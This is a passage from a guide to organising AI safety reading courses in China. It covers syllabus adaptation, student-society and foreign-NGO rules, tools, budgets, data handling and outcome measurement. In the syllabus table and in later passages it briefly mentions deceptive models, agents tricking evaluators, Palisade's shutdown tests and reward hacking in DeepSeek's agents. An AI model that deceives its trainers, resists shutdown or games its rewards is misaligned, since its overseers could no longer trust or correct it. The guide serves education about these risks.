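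The adapted version starts by defining 失控 (loss of control). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Its entry, in Chinese and English, distinguishes between a thing no longer working as people intend and people losing the ability to manage it.

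| Original | Replacement | Discussion question | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate definition | Tsinghua CISS entry on 失控, read at home | Can a system fail in the first sense while people can still stop it? | The Chinese word covers both, and the course is mainly about the second |
| Cotra's essay in full | An extract of about 2,000 words, in English or an authorised translation | Which step in the argument is weakest? | The Chinese texts chosen here do not explain in detail how training could produce a deceptive model |
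| Christiano's essay | Lianhe Zaobao explainer | Its writer compares the July agents to a student who tricks the examiner. Where does the comparison fail? | It is short, recent and already in Chinese |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | TC260 box on autonomous behaviour; Palisade's report as optional reading | What must you know about a test before you accept its result? | Students see the concern in a Chinese official text, then trace it to evidence |
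| American or European policy brief | Half-page Chinese summary of CAICT's criteria and ranking | Which rating would you change, and what evidence would you give? | Students can argue with a Chinese institution's reasoning |

This week would replace week 7 in the eight-week plan for 24 undergraduates, and misuse would move to the week on evaluations. At 120 English words a minute, students would need about 17 minutes to read Cotra's extract. The explainer has roughly 2,000 Chinese characters, so most students should finish it within ten minutes. That leaves 18 of the 45 reading minutes for the box, the ranking and a second look at Cotra. The 35-minute discussion would include 15 minutes on her argument and 20 on the ranking.

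Christiano's essay is the biggest loss, because the explainer covers one dramatic intrusion and has little about people gradually giving up control. A facilitator can cover some of this by asking students which decisions a university might hand to AI agents over ten years, and which of those it could easily take back. A cohort with more technical experience could also read the section on assessing loss-of-control risk in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

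### Too much adaptation, or too little

An organiser who replaces every Western text with an official Chinese one may unintentionally remove the hardest arguments. Governance frameworks list risks and countermeasures but rarely include a detailed argument for why a capable model might learn to deceive its trainers. Students could memorise five principles in such a course without learning why a model that passes every test might still be unsafe. They would then understand "loss of control" only in the first sense in the Tsinghua glossary, a machine that malfunctions, which engineers already know how to discuss.

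This is why Cotra's extract is worth keeping even though it is foreign, old and in English. At the end of the meeting, the facilitator can ask students to explain in three sentences, without citing any document, why a more capable system might be harder to correct. If they can say only that the authorities consider it a risk, the next cohort needs more of the original argument.

A course can use local names and still be poorly adapted to students in China. It may replace ChatGPT with DeepSeek and the AI Act with TC260's framework, yet still assume that students have savings to donate or can move to California after graduation. Students may then treat alignment as a foreign hobby, much as Lao Mein feared. To check for this, the facilitator can ask each student what example they would use to explain the week's material to a classmate. If they all repeat the example from the reading, the facilitator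 should ask them to find one from their own degree subject, and use the best of these with the next cohort.

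## Running a course in China

A course on a mainland campus first needs a host, because an unapproved student society may not hold any activities. The rules for student societies and foreign nonprofits are public, but it is unknown how strictly universities apply them to a few students reading papers together.

### Finding a host

An organiser can work through a registered student society, a professor or a domestic organisation, or help students enrol individually in overseas courses. The first row of the table below is based on national rules. The other rows are partly inferred, because arrangements vary between departments and providers.

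| Arrangement | Who is responsible | Permission | Who can join | Money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered society | Host department and adviser | Registration, then approval of each activity | Students of that university | University funds; no membership fees | Slow to set up |
| Professor's informal seminar | Professor and department | Department's own rules | Anyone the professor may admit | Often none needed | Depends on one person's time |
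| Domestic organisation's online course | The organisation | Depends on its registration and permitted business | Students anywhere | Fees, grants or its own budget | Students can drop out unnoticed |
| Individual enrolment in a foreign course | Provider and student | Provider's admission and terms | Students with good English and lawful access | Provider's fee, if any | Little discussion in Chinese |

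The national rules for university student societies are the *高校学生社团建设管理办法* (2020). According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Communist Youth League and the Communist Party group in the Ministry of Education issued them. Beijing Forestry University still cited them as the basis for the society rules it posted in March 2026.

A new student society needs at least 20 founders who are enrolled at the university and have no disciplinary record. It also needs a constitution, at least one adviser (指导教师) from the university's staff, and a host unit (业务指导单位), normally a relevant department or research institute on campus. The application covers the founders' grades and political conduct, and the university's Party committee makes the final decision.

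A university will not register a reading group as a student society if it is formed jointly with another university or resembles an existing society on the same campus. Members must be students of the university and may join no more than two societies. A course for students from several universities therefore needs a different host, or a separate group on each campus.

A society can also lose its registration later if its membership stays below 20. If 13 of 24 participants finish the course and the others leave, the society has only 17 members, including three facilitators and a coordinator. A new team will often do better to offer its course through an existing AI or cybersecurity society.

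If the team registers, "academic and technological" (学术科技类) is the natural category. A society in the volunteer and public-welfare category must have Party members as its adviser and main leader. In every category, the leader must rank in the top half of the class academically.

A professor's seminar avoids the 20-founder rule and gives students someone who can correct technical mistakes. If a professor is willing, this is probably the simplest arrangement for a first group on one campus. The professor should ask the department whether students from elsewhere may attend. A domestic organisation makes more sense for students spread across many cities, but it should check that its registration permits training, especially if it charges a fee.

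### Getting permission for meetings and speakers

Even after a society registers, the national rules require its members to agree on each activity collectively, its adviser to consent and its host unit to approve it.

At Beijing Normal University, a student society's adviser approves, attends and supervises its activities and checks its publicity. Hunan University of Science and Technology also has advisers monitor spending and review the accounts. An organiser should therefore show a prospective adviser the full reading list and timetable and explain how many approvals the course will need. Advisers serve for one year at a time and normally look after at most two societies. Universities are supposed to count this work towards advisers' duties, which is worth mentioning to a busy lecturer.

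Tsinghua University's 2020 approval rules, for example, require an application at least five working days before an ordinary student activity and seven before one on a stricter track. The stricter track covers any event with more than 400 people, foreign guests, guests from Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, or overseas funding. It also covers lectures, forums and salons in philosophy or social science, and online events connected with Tsinghua that anyone can join.

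A weekly meeting of eight students on interpretability would probably count as an ordinary event. A researcher from another mainland university could visit without moving it to the stricter track, unless they are prominent or controversial. A public talk on AI governance might count as social science, and a video call with a researcher in London would probably count as an event with a foreign guest. It is safer to ask the Youth League committee, because Tsinghua can stop an unapproved event and discipline the students responsible. The rules cover events run by individual students as well as by societies.

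Organisers must apply again to change an approved event's time, content, format or size, so it is worth submitting all eight meetings together, with a reserve date and an online alternative, and asking whether one approval can cover them. Starting the application a month before the first meeting leaves time for corrections. Other universities have their own deadlines, so Tsinghua's are only a guide.

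### When a foreign organisation is involved

The Law on Administration of Activities of Overseas Nongovernmental Organizations (2016) governs nonprofits from outside mainland China, including foundations and think tanks. The police handle registration. According to ChinaFile, an American online magazine, a foreign nonprofit can operate on the mainland either by registering a representative office or by filing a temporary activity.

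A single course would normally use the second route, which requires a Chinese partner that is a state organ, a people's organisation, a public institution or a social organisation. A public university should qualify as a public institution, but a student society inside it probably can't be the partner on its own. Companies don't qualify, so whether a "social enterprise" can be the partner depends on how it is registered.

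If a foreign foundation offers a student 5,000 yuan to run three cohorts, the student can't just accept a bank transfer. The foundation and the university would first need a written agreement, and the university would obtain any approvals that other rules require. At least 15 days before the course starts, the university would file the agreement with the police, along with the course's purpose, place, dates, costs and source of funds. In a Chinese manual that ChinaFile has published with an English translation, the Chinese partner (here, the university) files on a Ministry of Public Security platform.

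A temporary activity can last up to a year, which is enough for one eight-week course but not for a permanent programme. The money must go through the university's bank account, with separate bookkeeping. The foundation must use the name in the filing and may not recruit members on the mainland. Within 30 days of the activity ending, the foundation and the university must report on what they did and spent.

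The law applies to the person receiving the money as well as to the foundation. If a foreign nonprofit has neither an office nor a filing, people on the mainland may not accept its funding or act as its agent. Anyone who knowingly does so can face a warning and confiscation, or up to ten days' detention in serious cases. Foreign nonprofits also may not fund political activities, so a course on lobbying for AI legislation would be riskier than one on testing models.

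The law is less clear on some common cases. Using a freely licensed syllabus is probably outside the law because it involves no foreign money or instructions. But the law has no provision for online teaching, so it is uncertain whether a foreign nonprofit that enrols individuals on the mainland is carrying out an activity there. A foreign nonprofit paying a mainland student to lead a cohort is closer to the situations the law describes. The nonprofit and the student should both consult a Chinese lawyer before agreeing to this.

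Separate state rules govern exchanges between foreign and mainland universities, and this route may suit a professor with an established academic partnership. The English translation that the Beijing police posted in October 2018 shows the law as it was passed in April 2016. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, says the law was amended in November 2017, so anyone preparing a filing should use the current Chinese text.

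University rules can be stricter than this law. Student societies should in principle have no foreign dealings without the Party committee's approval. Peking University's 2019 rules also forbid societies from joining overseas organisations, so an organiser there should not describe a reading group as the local branch of a foreign network.

### Rooms, platforms and AI models

At Tsinghua, students can apply for a room only after their activity is approved. The academic affairs office allocates ordinary classrooms, and the Youth League committee handles student activity rooms. A room that seats 12 around one table is better for a cohort than a lecture theatre because students can see each other.

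Before announcing a course, an organiser should check that participants in China are allowed to use every tool it requires. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits mainland China and Hong Kong, and OpenAI may suspend the account of anyone who uses ChatGPT, or offers others access to it, from an unlisted place. The same applies to OpenAI's API, which lets programmers connect their own software to its models. Anthropic's terms prohibit use of its services in China. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the ban also covers organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate.

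UC Today (2020) reported that Zoom would stop selling directly in mainland China in August 2020 and work through local partners, but that users there could still join meetings. The New School's *How to Access and Use Zoom in China* directs students to one partner's app. A domestic platform is simpler for a cohort whose members are all in China.

| Need | Common tool abroad | Position on the mainland | Lawful substitute |
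|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot exercise | ChatGPT or Claude | Providers do not offer access | DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi |
| Video meeting | Zoom | Sales through partners; users may join | 腾讯会议 (Tencent Meeting) |
| Shared notes and forms | Google Docs and Forms | Networks block Google | 腾讯文档 (Tencent Docs) or 飞书 (Feishu) |
| Recorded lecture | YouTube | Networks block the site | A file shared with the owner's permission, or a Chinese lecture |
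| Code | GitHub | Blocked at times in the past | Gitee, or a local copy if the licence allows |
| Technical work on a model | A foreign API | Depends on the provider | A small open-weight model |
| Course website | Provider's own page | Varies | Files the provider allows others to share |

About two weeks before the course, someone should check that every link opens on both the campus network and an ordinary mobile connection. If a page is unavailable, the organiser can ask its owner for a file or choose another text. Students shouldn't have to work out for themselves how to get a required reading, partly because those with contacts abroad would have an unfair advantage.

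Open-weight models suit practical sessions because a class can keep using the same version after a web service changes. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the licence may still limit what users do with a model. The facilitator should download one small model in advance, read its licence and check that it runs on the computers students will use.

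China's draft export controls of October 2026 shouldn't affect such a class. They concern transfers abroad, mostly of very large or high-ranking models, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. But the controls could affect a project that sends unpublished model weights to a foreign collaborator. Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since 16 October, even though the list is still a draft, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

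### Finding and training facilitators

Nobody has published a count of people in China who have been trained to lead these discussions, so a first team should assume it will have to train its own discussion leaders. Three founders could work through the base curriculum together the term before the course starts and take turns leading. From the second round, the best candidates are former students who attended regularly and asked others good questions, even if they were not the strongest programmers.

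Four hours of training is enough for a first attempt. The team can spend the first hour reading one course text and choosing discussion questions. Over the next two hours, each of the three facilitators leads a 20-minute practice discussion and gets 20 minutes of feedback. The last hour covers difficult situations, such as a technical question nobody can answer, a student who dominates, or a discussion that moves far from the approved topic. It would help a lot to have a graduate student who can answer technical questions by message during the course.

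Paying facilitators makes it easier for students who need paid work to take the role, and gives the organiser more reason to expect them to prepare. The national rules for societies mention honours for student leaders but not wages, so a society should ask the university's finance office before promising any. A professor may be able to pay facilitators through an existing student-assistant scheme, and a domestic organisation can sign an ordinary contract with them. If there is no money, the organiser should tell facilitators how many hours to expect (about 36 each) and arrange for someone to share the work.

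### Recruiting students

A registered society's adviser must approve its announcements, online or on paper. A new WeChat public account also needs approval from the university's student affairs department, so using the host department's existing account saves time. A professor's message to a class list may work better than a poster, because it shows students that a staff member supports the course.

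The announcement should give the host's name, the language of the readings, the weekly hours and the two possible meeting times. It should also say that the course carries no credit and whether it offers a certificate. A 15-minute application will discourage some casual applicants without requiring a long essay. A society can admit only its own university's students as members, but an online course can advertise more widely and should choose channels that reach students at different kinds of university.

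### Money and a sample budget

A campus course can be cheap. Universities are supposed to set aside at least 20 yuan per student each year for student societies. An ordinary undergraduate university of average size has 17,518 students, so its minimum would be about 350,000 yuan. If it had 100 societies and split that money equally, each would get about 3,500 yuan.

Societies may not charge membership fees and should in principle take no outside money. If sponsorship is necessary, the university must check that it is lawful and handle the money through the university's own accounts. These rules apply whether the sponsor is a Chinese technology company or a foreign foundation. A domestic organisation outside the university can usually draw on more sources of funding. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 included an item on AI safety funding, which may be a useful starting point.

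Foreign funding is better documented but harder to use. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, closed its programme for university groups and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, an organisation that supports student organisers. A mainland group would have to ask whether Kairos accepts applications from China, and would then need a legal way to receive the money.

The illustrative budget below uses assumed prices in yuan and covers three cohorts of eight over eight weeks. The first column is for a course with a campus room and unpaid student organisers. The second is for a course run by a domestic organisation that rents a room and pays 40 yuan an hour.

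| Item | Calculation | Campus, unpaid | Rented room, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 48 hours at 80 yuan | 0 | 3,840 |
| Facilitators | 108 hours at 40 yuan | 0 | 4,320 |
| Coordinator | 46 hours at 40 yuan | 0 | 1,840 |
| Printed readings | 27 people, 7 weeks, 12 pages at 0.20 yuan | 454 | 454 |
| Snacks at 10 yuan per person | 2 meetings, or all 8 | 540 | 2,160 |
| Online meeting account | Two months | 0 | 100 |
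| Use of domestic AI models | 24 students at 5 yuan | 120 | 120 |
| One guest's travel | Domestic train fare | 0 | 600 |
| Reserve | 10 per cent | 111 | 1,343 |
| Total | | 1,225 | 14,777 |

The paid course costs about 616 yuan for each student who starts, or 1,137 for each who finishes if 13 complete it. This excludes translation, and the small first round of about 63 hours would add 2,520 yuan at the same hourly rate. If money runs short, the organiser can cut snacks and the guest's travel before cutting facilitators' preparation time.

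### Records and participants' data

A society needs records to pass its annual review, which covers its members, activities, finances and adviser. Southwest Jiaotong University also asks for the number of members in each year group, the remaining funds and the society's registered media accounts. A society that fails its review normally has three to six months to fix the problems and can't run a course during that time. A small group needs only one shared folder of approvals, receipts, announcements and attendance records, as long as the adviser and at least two students can open it.

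China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, requires a course organiser to have a clear purpose for collecting applicants' personal information and to collect only what that purpose needs. Sending the information abroad brings further requirements, generally including separate consent, so a foreign online form is a poor choice even if it loads in China. The university or a lawyer can confirm which rules apply to a particular course.

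Most courses need only an applicant's name, contact details, university, subject, year, free times and a short answer about motivation. Identity card numbers are unnecessary, and facilitators shouldn't record students' political opinions. Organizers shouldn't put completed applications into a chatbot to sort them.

The coordinator can keep contact details in one restricted file and record attendance and completion in a second file, with numbers instead of names. After the course, the coordinator deletes contact details that neither the host nor the students need. The second file is still useful for measuring reach. Before publishing figures from it, the organiser should merge very small groups, because an entry such as "one law student from a vocational college" may identify someone.

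### Typical failures and early signs

No Chinese group has published an account of why it closed. The problems below are inferred from the rules above and from student groups abroad, whose organisers consider succession a serious difficulty.

Months before a founder graduates, there is often a sign that the group will struggle afterwards: only one person can answer the host's questions or open the attendance file. By the fourth week of a course, a younger student should be running some meetings and joining conversations with the adviser. The handover takes time because the Youth League committee has to approve a society's new leader, who must also meet the grade requirement. If no successor is ready by spring, the group can offer its materials to a professor or another society before the founder leaves.

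Signs that a host may withdraw include approvals that arrive later each week, staff asking again about readings they have already accepted, and an adviser who stops attending. The organiser should arrange a meeting at once and ask which text, guest or source of funds is causing concern. Replacing one public lecture may solve the problem. If the host withdraws approval, a society has to stop its activities, including any in private chat groups, until it has permission again.

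Groups are most likely to lose their venue around examinations and large campus events. If the room is confirmed only one week at a time, the organiser should expect to lose it at least once. The organiser can easily include a reserve date in the original application. Meeting online can also help, but the university may treat this as a change of format that needs new approval.

A chat group of 24 members can go without any discussion. Early on, only the coordinator posts, and students acknowledge messages without asking anything. Sending more reminders will make this worse. Students find it easier to speak in separate groups of eight, where each facilitator can ask one student a week to post a question from the reading.

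## How far the courses reach and what participants do next

No organiser of an AI safety course in mainland China, including Concordia AI and the Beijing mathematics institute BIMSA, appears to have published which universities its participants attended, what they studied or which provinces they lived in. NYU Shanghai and AI Safety Hong Kong publish no participant numbers. Other groups may have no public record. In a review of its work in 2023, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups worldwide used its curricula, but it didn't list them, so Chinese groups could be among them.

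Most people who attended BIMSA's course in person probably came from nearby research universities, but this is a rough guess based on the course's prerequisites and the weekday timetable that Tsinghua University listed. Others could have joined from anywhere by Zoom.

### Views, members and finishers

The large numbers in organisers' reports are often not counts of students. A magazine interview on AI safety drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat, but only "a few people" contacted the interviewee as a result, according to the interviewee's comment under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*.

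Online events also have far fewer participants than registrations. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* reports 400 registrations for a conference with 40 sessions. About 140 to 150 of them joined the chat server, 60 to 100 took part in sessions, and 19 answered the survey afterwards. An organiser could truthfully give the event's size as 400 or 60, depending on the measure used. The size of a WeChat group is just as easy to misread, because people who lose interest often stay in it.

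AIS Collab Germany, which is linked to AI Safety Collab and serves students and professionals, has changed how it counts "active" participants. In 2023 and 2024 it counted people who came to at least one session, but in spring 2025 it counted everyone whom organisers had assigned to a group. The rise in active participants from 73 to 76 per cent of accepted applicants therefore compares two different measures. *Better Futures Fellowship*, the page for AI Safety Collab's latest programme, reports 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants across 11 courses, but not how many finished.

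### Why elite campuses are likely to dominate

Without intake figures, nobody can say how far elite campuses dominate the Chinese courses. But several ordinary choices favour students from those campuses, even when organisers never ask about university rank.

English is probably the biggest barrier to taking part. Elite campuses admit students with high marks in the university entrance examination, which includes a foreign language, usually English. Some students may not even fill in an application form if it is in English. Writing a Chinese form takes an hour or two, and a small first round of summaries and translations would add about 63 hours. No course has published a comparison of who applies or finishes with and without translations, so paying for them is a reasonable choice with an uncertain benefit.

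A machine-learning prerequisite shuts out most law and humanities students, along with engineers whose department teaches the subject late. Columbia University's student group expects participants to know about deep neural networks before they start, according to CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship*. MAIA offers a self-paced introduction to fill the gap. A Chinese organiser could run a two-hour introduction before week 1, which would take perhaps six hours to prepare the first time. There is little evidence that this keeps beginners on a course. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe a technical course at the University of British Columbia that grouped people by rough technical level and set no homework. They thought retention was strong, but suspect this was because they served free dinner at every meeting.

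Selective admission tends to reward applicants who have already had opportunities. For example, asking about research experience favours students whose universities have laboratories. Reviewers may also judge applicants less accurately than they think. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites one senior researcher's ratings of the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating later changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, so many individuals' ratings moved by more than a point. The two strongest performers were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". These are one person's judgements of people already in the field, and first-time applicants in China could be easier or harder to judge.

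An organiser can set a minimum standard, such as a coherent answer to one question, and draw lots among those who meet it, reserving some places for each university tier. The draw takes almost no resources, though it may let in more people who drop out. AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of 83 applicants in summer 2024 and 38 finished, so a course can accept nearly every applicant and still have almost half of them finish.

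Personal networks matter most in recruitment, and department channels reach further than founders' friends. Lucy and Josh found that department newsletters worked better than any other publicity. Yixiong and Parv report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that they got the best return at Georgia Tech, an American university, from mailing lists for particular degrees and subjects, followed by campus screens and word of mouth. For an online course, asking 20 departments at less prestigious universities to forward a notice might take ten hours. But the American and Canadian groups were both recruiting on their own campuses, and a Chinese department has less reason to help organisers it doesn't know.

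A venue in a big city excludes anyone who can't travel there in the evening, and some campuses don't admit outsiders. CAIAC can't accept people from outside Columbia in autumn and spring because of campus security, but its remote summer session takes students from other New York universities. Moving a course online costs little, but it doesn't by itself spread participants evenly. Of AI Safety Collab's 234 participants in 2025, 32 were in London and 15 in Paris. None of the 15 cities that AIS Collab Germany names is in China, but those cities account for only 122 participants, so some of the other 112 could have been in China.

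Finally, researchers who might give talks or supervise projects are mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. The university groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* include several at four elite universities: Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Students elsewhere could work with a remote mentor, who might need to give only an hour a fortnight if experienced organisers handle the weekly supervision. Georgia Tech began a similar arrangement in 2025, with faculty as mentors and organisers as research managers. More than 30 students responded, and six projects were under way that summer, though it was too early for results. An organiser at the University of Chicago reported that student research managers had worked well there. Neither group tested the arrangement with students at another university.

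### Completion rates abroad

Results from other countries help an organiser plan, but they don't show what would happen in China. ENAIS advertises a 63 per cent completion rate for "previous iterations" of AI Safety Collab, without giving a sample size or defining completion. The figure matches the rate for one of two rounds that AIS Collab Germany documented from weekly attendance logs and surveys.

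| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Finished | 30 | 38 |
| Finishers as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |
| Finishers as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
| Projects handed in | Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Survey replies | About 18 | About 8 |

If ENAIS took its figure from the summer round, it used the round with the higher completion rate and left out applicants who never attended. Across both rounds, 55 per cent of those who attended and 34 per cent of applicants finished. Finishing the summer 2024 course can't have required attending the last session, because 38 people finished but attendance at that session was around 48 per cent, or about 29 people if that percentage refers to the 60 who started.

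A course's completion rate depends heavily on what counts as completion. In BlueDot's June 2024 course, 67 per cent of participants attended session 8, but only 50 per cent completed a project (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). If the German programme had required a project, its summer completion rate would have been about 3 per cent.

Survey answers are weaker evidence than attendance. AIS Collab Germany estimates that 25 to 50 per cent of participants would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. The summer 2024 survey had eight replies, so 25 per cent is two people. The same applies to the quarter of participants who expressed an interest in an AI safety career. People who enjoyed the course were probably more likely to answer. Everyone in these rounds had chosen to apply, so even an accurate completion rate describes people who were already curious.

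### What happened to careers

The most detailed career figures come from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. The organisers received 450 applications and made 342 offers, at a cost of roughly £440 a student. They judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later they searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, surveyed alumni, and counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time.

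That is an increase of 105 people, but 85 of them had already said on their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot thinks the course helped those 85 enter it sooner. The other 20, about 6 per cent of those offered a place, had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. If all 20 changed career because of the course, it cost about £7,500 per career change.

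Even the smaller number has problems. BlueDot's own staff decided what counted as AI safety work and whether participants would have done it without the course. Nobody checked what happened to the 108 applicants who got no offer, some of whom may have entered the field anyway. BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022, so the 342 may include people who missed much of the course. Demand for AI safety staff grew over the same two years, which would have raised the count even without the course.

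BlueDot Impact's more recent claims are bigger but less informative. On a job board, it says it has trained more than 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, and that "hundreds" of graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. It doesn't explain how it counted them. Elsewhere it claims that a quarter of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters points out that it doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it followed up.

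Lucy and Josh are more cautious about the UBC group. They had hoped to excite one to three students in the first year, but about 50 joined programmes and more than 150 joined the chat workspace. They knew of roughly seven former participants working in AI safety and guessed that the group had influenced some of them. Nobody did the optional project they offered during a holiday. A later one-day project event, held without mentors in the week before exams, drew two people.

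In anonymous surveys, students on the introductory course also rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 at the first session (22 replies) to 3.69 at the last (16 replies), while the median stayed at 3.5. Students who disagreed may have stopped coming. If the 16 were among the original 22 and the other six had averaged about 2.7 at the first session, the average would have risen this much without anyone changing their mind.

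Lucy and Josh suggest that AI safety jobs seemed out of reach, that some students had money worries or family expectations to meet, and that few academics at UBC were interested. All three could also be true at a provincial Chinese university, but nobody has published a comparable survey from one.

Bigger programmes have not solved the problem of self-selection either. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

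### From 200 applicants to 68 finishers

Suppose a Chinese organisation runs a free online course and gets 200 applications. The totals in this example are close to those from AIS Collab Germany's two rounds, which together had 201 applicants, 123 people who attended at least once and 68 who finished. No Chinese organiser has published a breakdown by university, so the example uses an invented one, in which elite campuses supply just over half the applicants and students from elsewhere drop out more often.

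The national figures exclude postgraduates. They are based on the newspaper estimate that Double First-Class universities have about 10 per cent of students, and on the assumption that the elite campuses among them are average in size for that group.

| Type of university | Students nationally | Applicants | Attend at least once | Finish | Finishers per million students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
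| Elite campus | 1.05 million | 110 | 72 | 43 | 41 |
| Other Double First-Class | 2.90 million | 40 | 24 | 13 | 4.5 |
| Other undergraduate | 17.93 million | 40 | 22 | 11 | 0.6 |
| Vocational diploma | 17.66 million | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Total | 39.54 million | 200 | 122 | 68 | 1.7 |

Elite campuses have about 3 per cent of students but 63 per cent of those who complete the course. Vocational diploma students make up 45 per cent of students, but only one of them completes it. A student at an elite campus is nearly 70 times as likely to complete the course as a student at an undergraduate university outside the Double First-Class list.

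Most of that gap exists before the course begins, since elite students are 47 times as likely to apply. If students in the two lowest rows finished at the elite rate, the course would gain seven or eight finishers. If twice as many of them applied and nothing else changed, it would gain 12, though 43 of the 80 finishers would still come from elite campuses. An organiser who wants wider reach should therefore spend any spare hours on recruitment first.

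AIS Collab Germany estimates that organisers and facilitators spent a combined nine to ten hours for each person who finished. At that rate, 68 finishers would take 610 to 680 hours. If an organisation published only "200 students reached", readers would not learn how many hours the course took or how many students finished it.

### Likely researchers or a broad intake

Yixiong and Parv make a strong case for spending those hours on graduate students, who are the most likely to become researchers. They are better qualified and more reliable than undergraduates, and most need only to redirect their research, whereas a capable first-year needs at least two years to gain enough technical skill for industry. At Georgia Tech, fewer than 20 per cent of people who took the introductory fellowship became engaged members, which is at most about 25 people from 16 cohorts of six to eight. China's leading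 research groups are few and mostly on elite campuses, so working with graduate students on those campuses would also put participants close to possible supervisors.

The students who look most promising often need the course least. In BlueDot's 2022 figures, more than four in five of the people who later entered the field had already wanted an AI safety career. Similarly, when the Chicago organiser argued for giving very junior students their first research experience, the Georgia Tech organisers replied that fewer than 5 per cent of the new undergraduates who came to them for research had no previous exposure to research. An introductory course may make more difference to a student whose university has no AI laboratory.

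The field may not be short of junior researchers. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grant-makers, and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. Her review covered the international field, and China could differ. Still, a course may achieve little if it only adds elite undergraduates to the many people already seeking research posts. An engineer who tests models for a company in Zhengzhou or a lawyer in a provincial regulator could use the same knowledge at work.

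Broad courses also have drawbacks. They need Chinese texts, more facilitators and more patience with dropouts, and most participants will never work on AI safety. If AI advances as fast as some researchers expect, spending years preparing first-year students could also be too slow.

On balance, the introductory course should admit students broadly, and the supervised projects after it should be selective, because adding a student to the course takes few extra resources but mentors have little time. Organisers can choose project participants by their work in the course, which gives vocational college students a fairer chance than choosing by CV. But an organisation with only one researcher and no Chinese materials would do better to start with a small graduate group. The case for broad admission would weaken if, after several rounds, almost nobody from outside the elite campuses had used the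 course in later study or work.

### What to record

A small team can collect enough to answer that question.

| When | Measures |
|---|---|
| Before the course | University, province, subject and year; current involvement in AI safety; career plans; a short explanation of one alignment problem |
| At the end | Meetings attended; work handed in; a new explanation of the same problem; reasons for leaving, where known |
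| Six months later | Current study or work; any further course, project or job application in AI safety; numbers contacted and numbers who replied |

The team should decide before the course starts who counts as a finisher, for example someone who attended six of eight meetings and handed in the final page. A marker who can't see the names or dates on the two explanations is less likely to find improvement merely because the organiser hopes for it. The organiser should report each average with the number of people who answered that question.

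The most useful addition would be to follow up applicants who were not admitted. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the admission line with those just below it, who should be similar. Assigning places by lottery would make the comparison fairer still, because only chance would decide who got a place. One commenter suggested that MATS, a selective research fellowship, hold a lottery among its best applicants. A reply objected that MATS couldn't risk choosing weaker fellows when artificial general intelligence was perhaps only a few years away. That objection applies much less to an eight-week introductory course with more applicants than places.

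Contacting 24 participants and 24 unsuccessful applicants takes eight hours at ten minutes each. The application form must ask for consent to this follow-up and to keeping contact details for six months. One round will be too small to be conclusive, because a result of three people in one group and one in the other could easily be chance. Several organisers could ask the same questions and combine their results.

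### Openings in 2026

Public sources show where AI safety work is done in China, but not how many jobs are open to recent students. University groups are the natural next step for someone who wants to do technical research. Students normally join one through a degree or a research assistant job, so a strong course project might help with an introduction but wouldn't replace admission to the university.

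The China AI Safety and Development Association is the most visible of the institutes, but it probably isn't a large employer. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that mainly represents China abroad, with its listed address at Tsinghua. Its members are better places to look for work, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which have all tested models for safety. According to Concordia AI, the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao said at the association's launch in 2025 that technical safety teams were growing in China.

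Companies have their own safety teams. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and on DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking in its agents. Anquan can mean either safety or security, so applicants may need to ask whether a vacancy involves testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting data or moderating content. Lao Mein wrote that people in China look down on unpaid volunteering. If that is right, companies' paid internships could attract students whom an unpaid project would put off.

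Among nonprofits, Concordia AI is the obvious organisation to approach, though applicants will need to ask whether it has vacancies.

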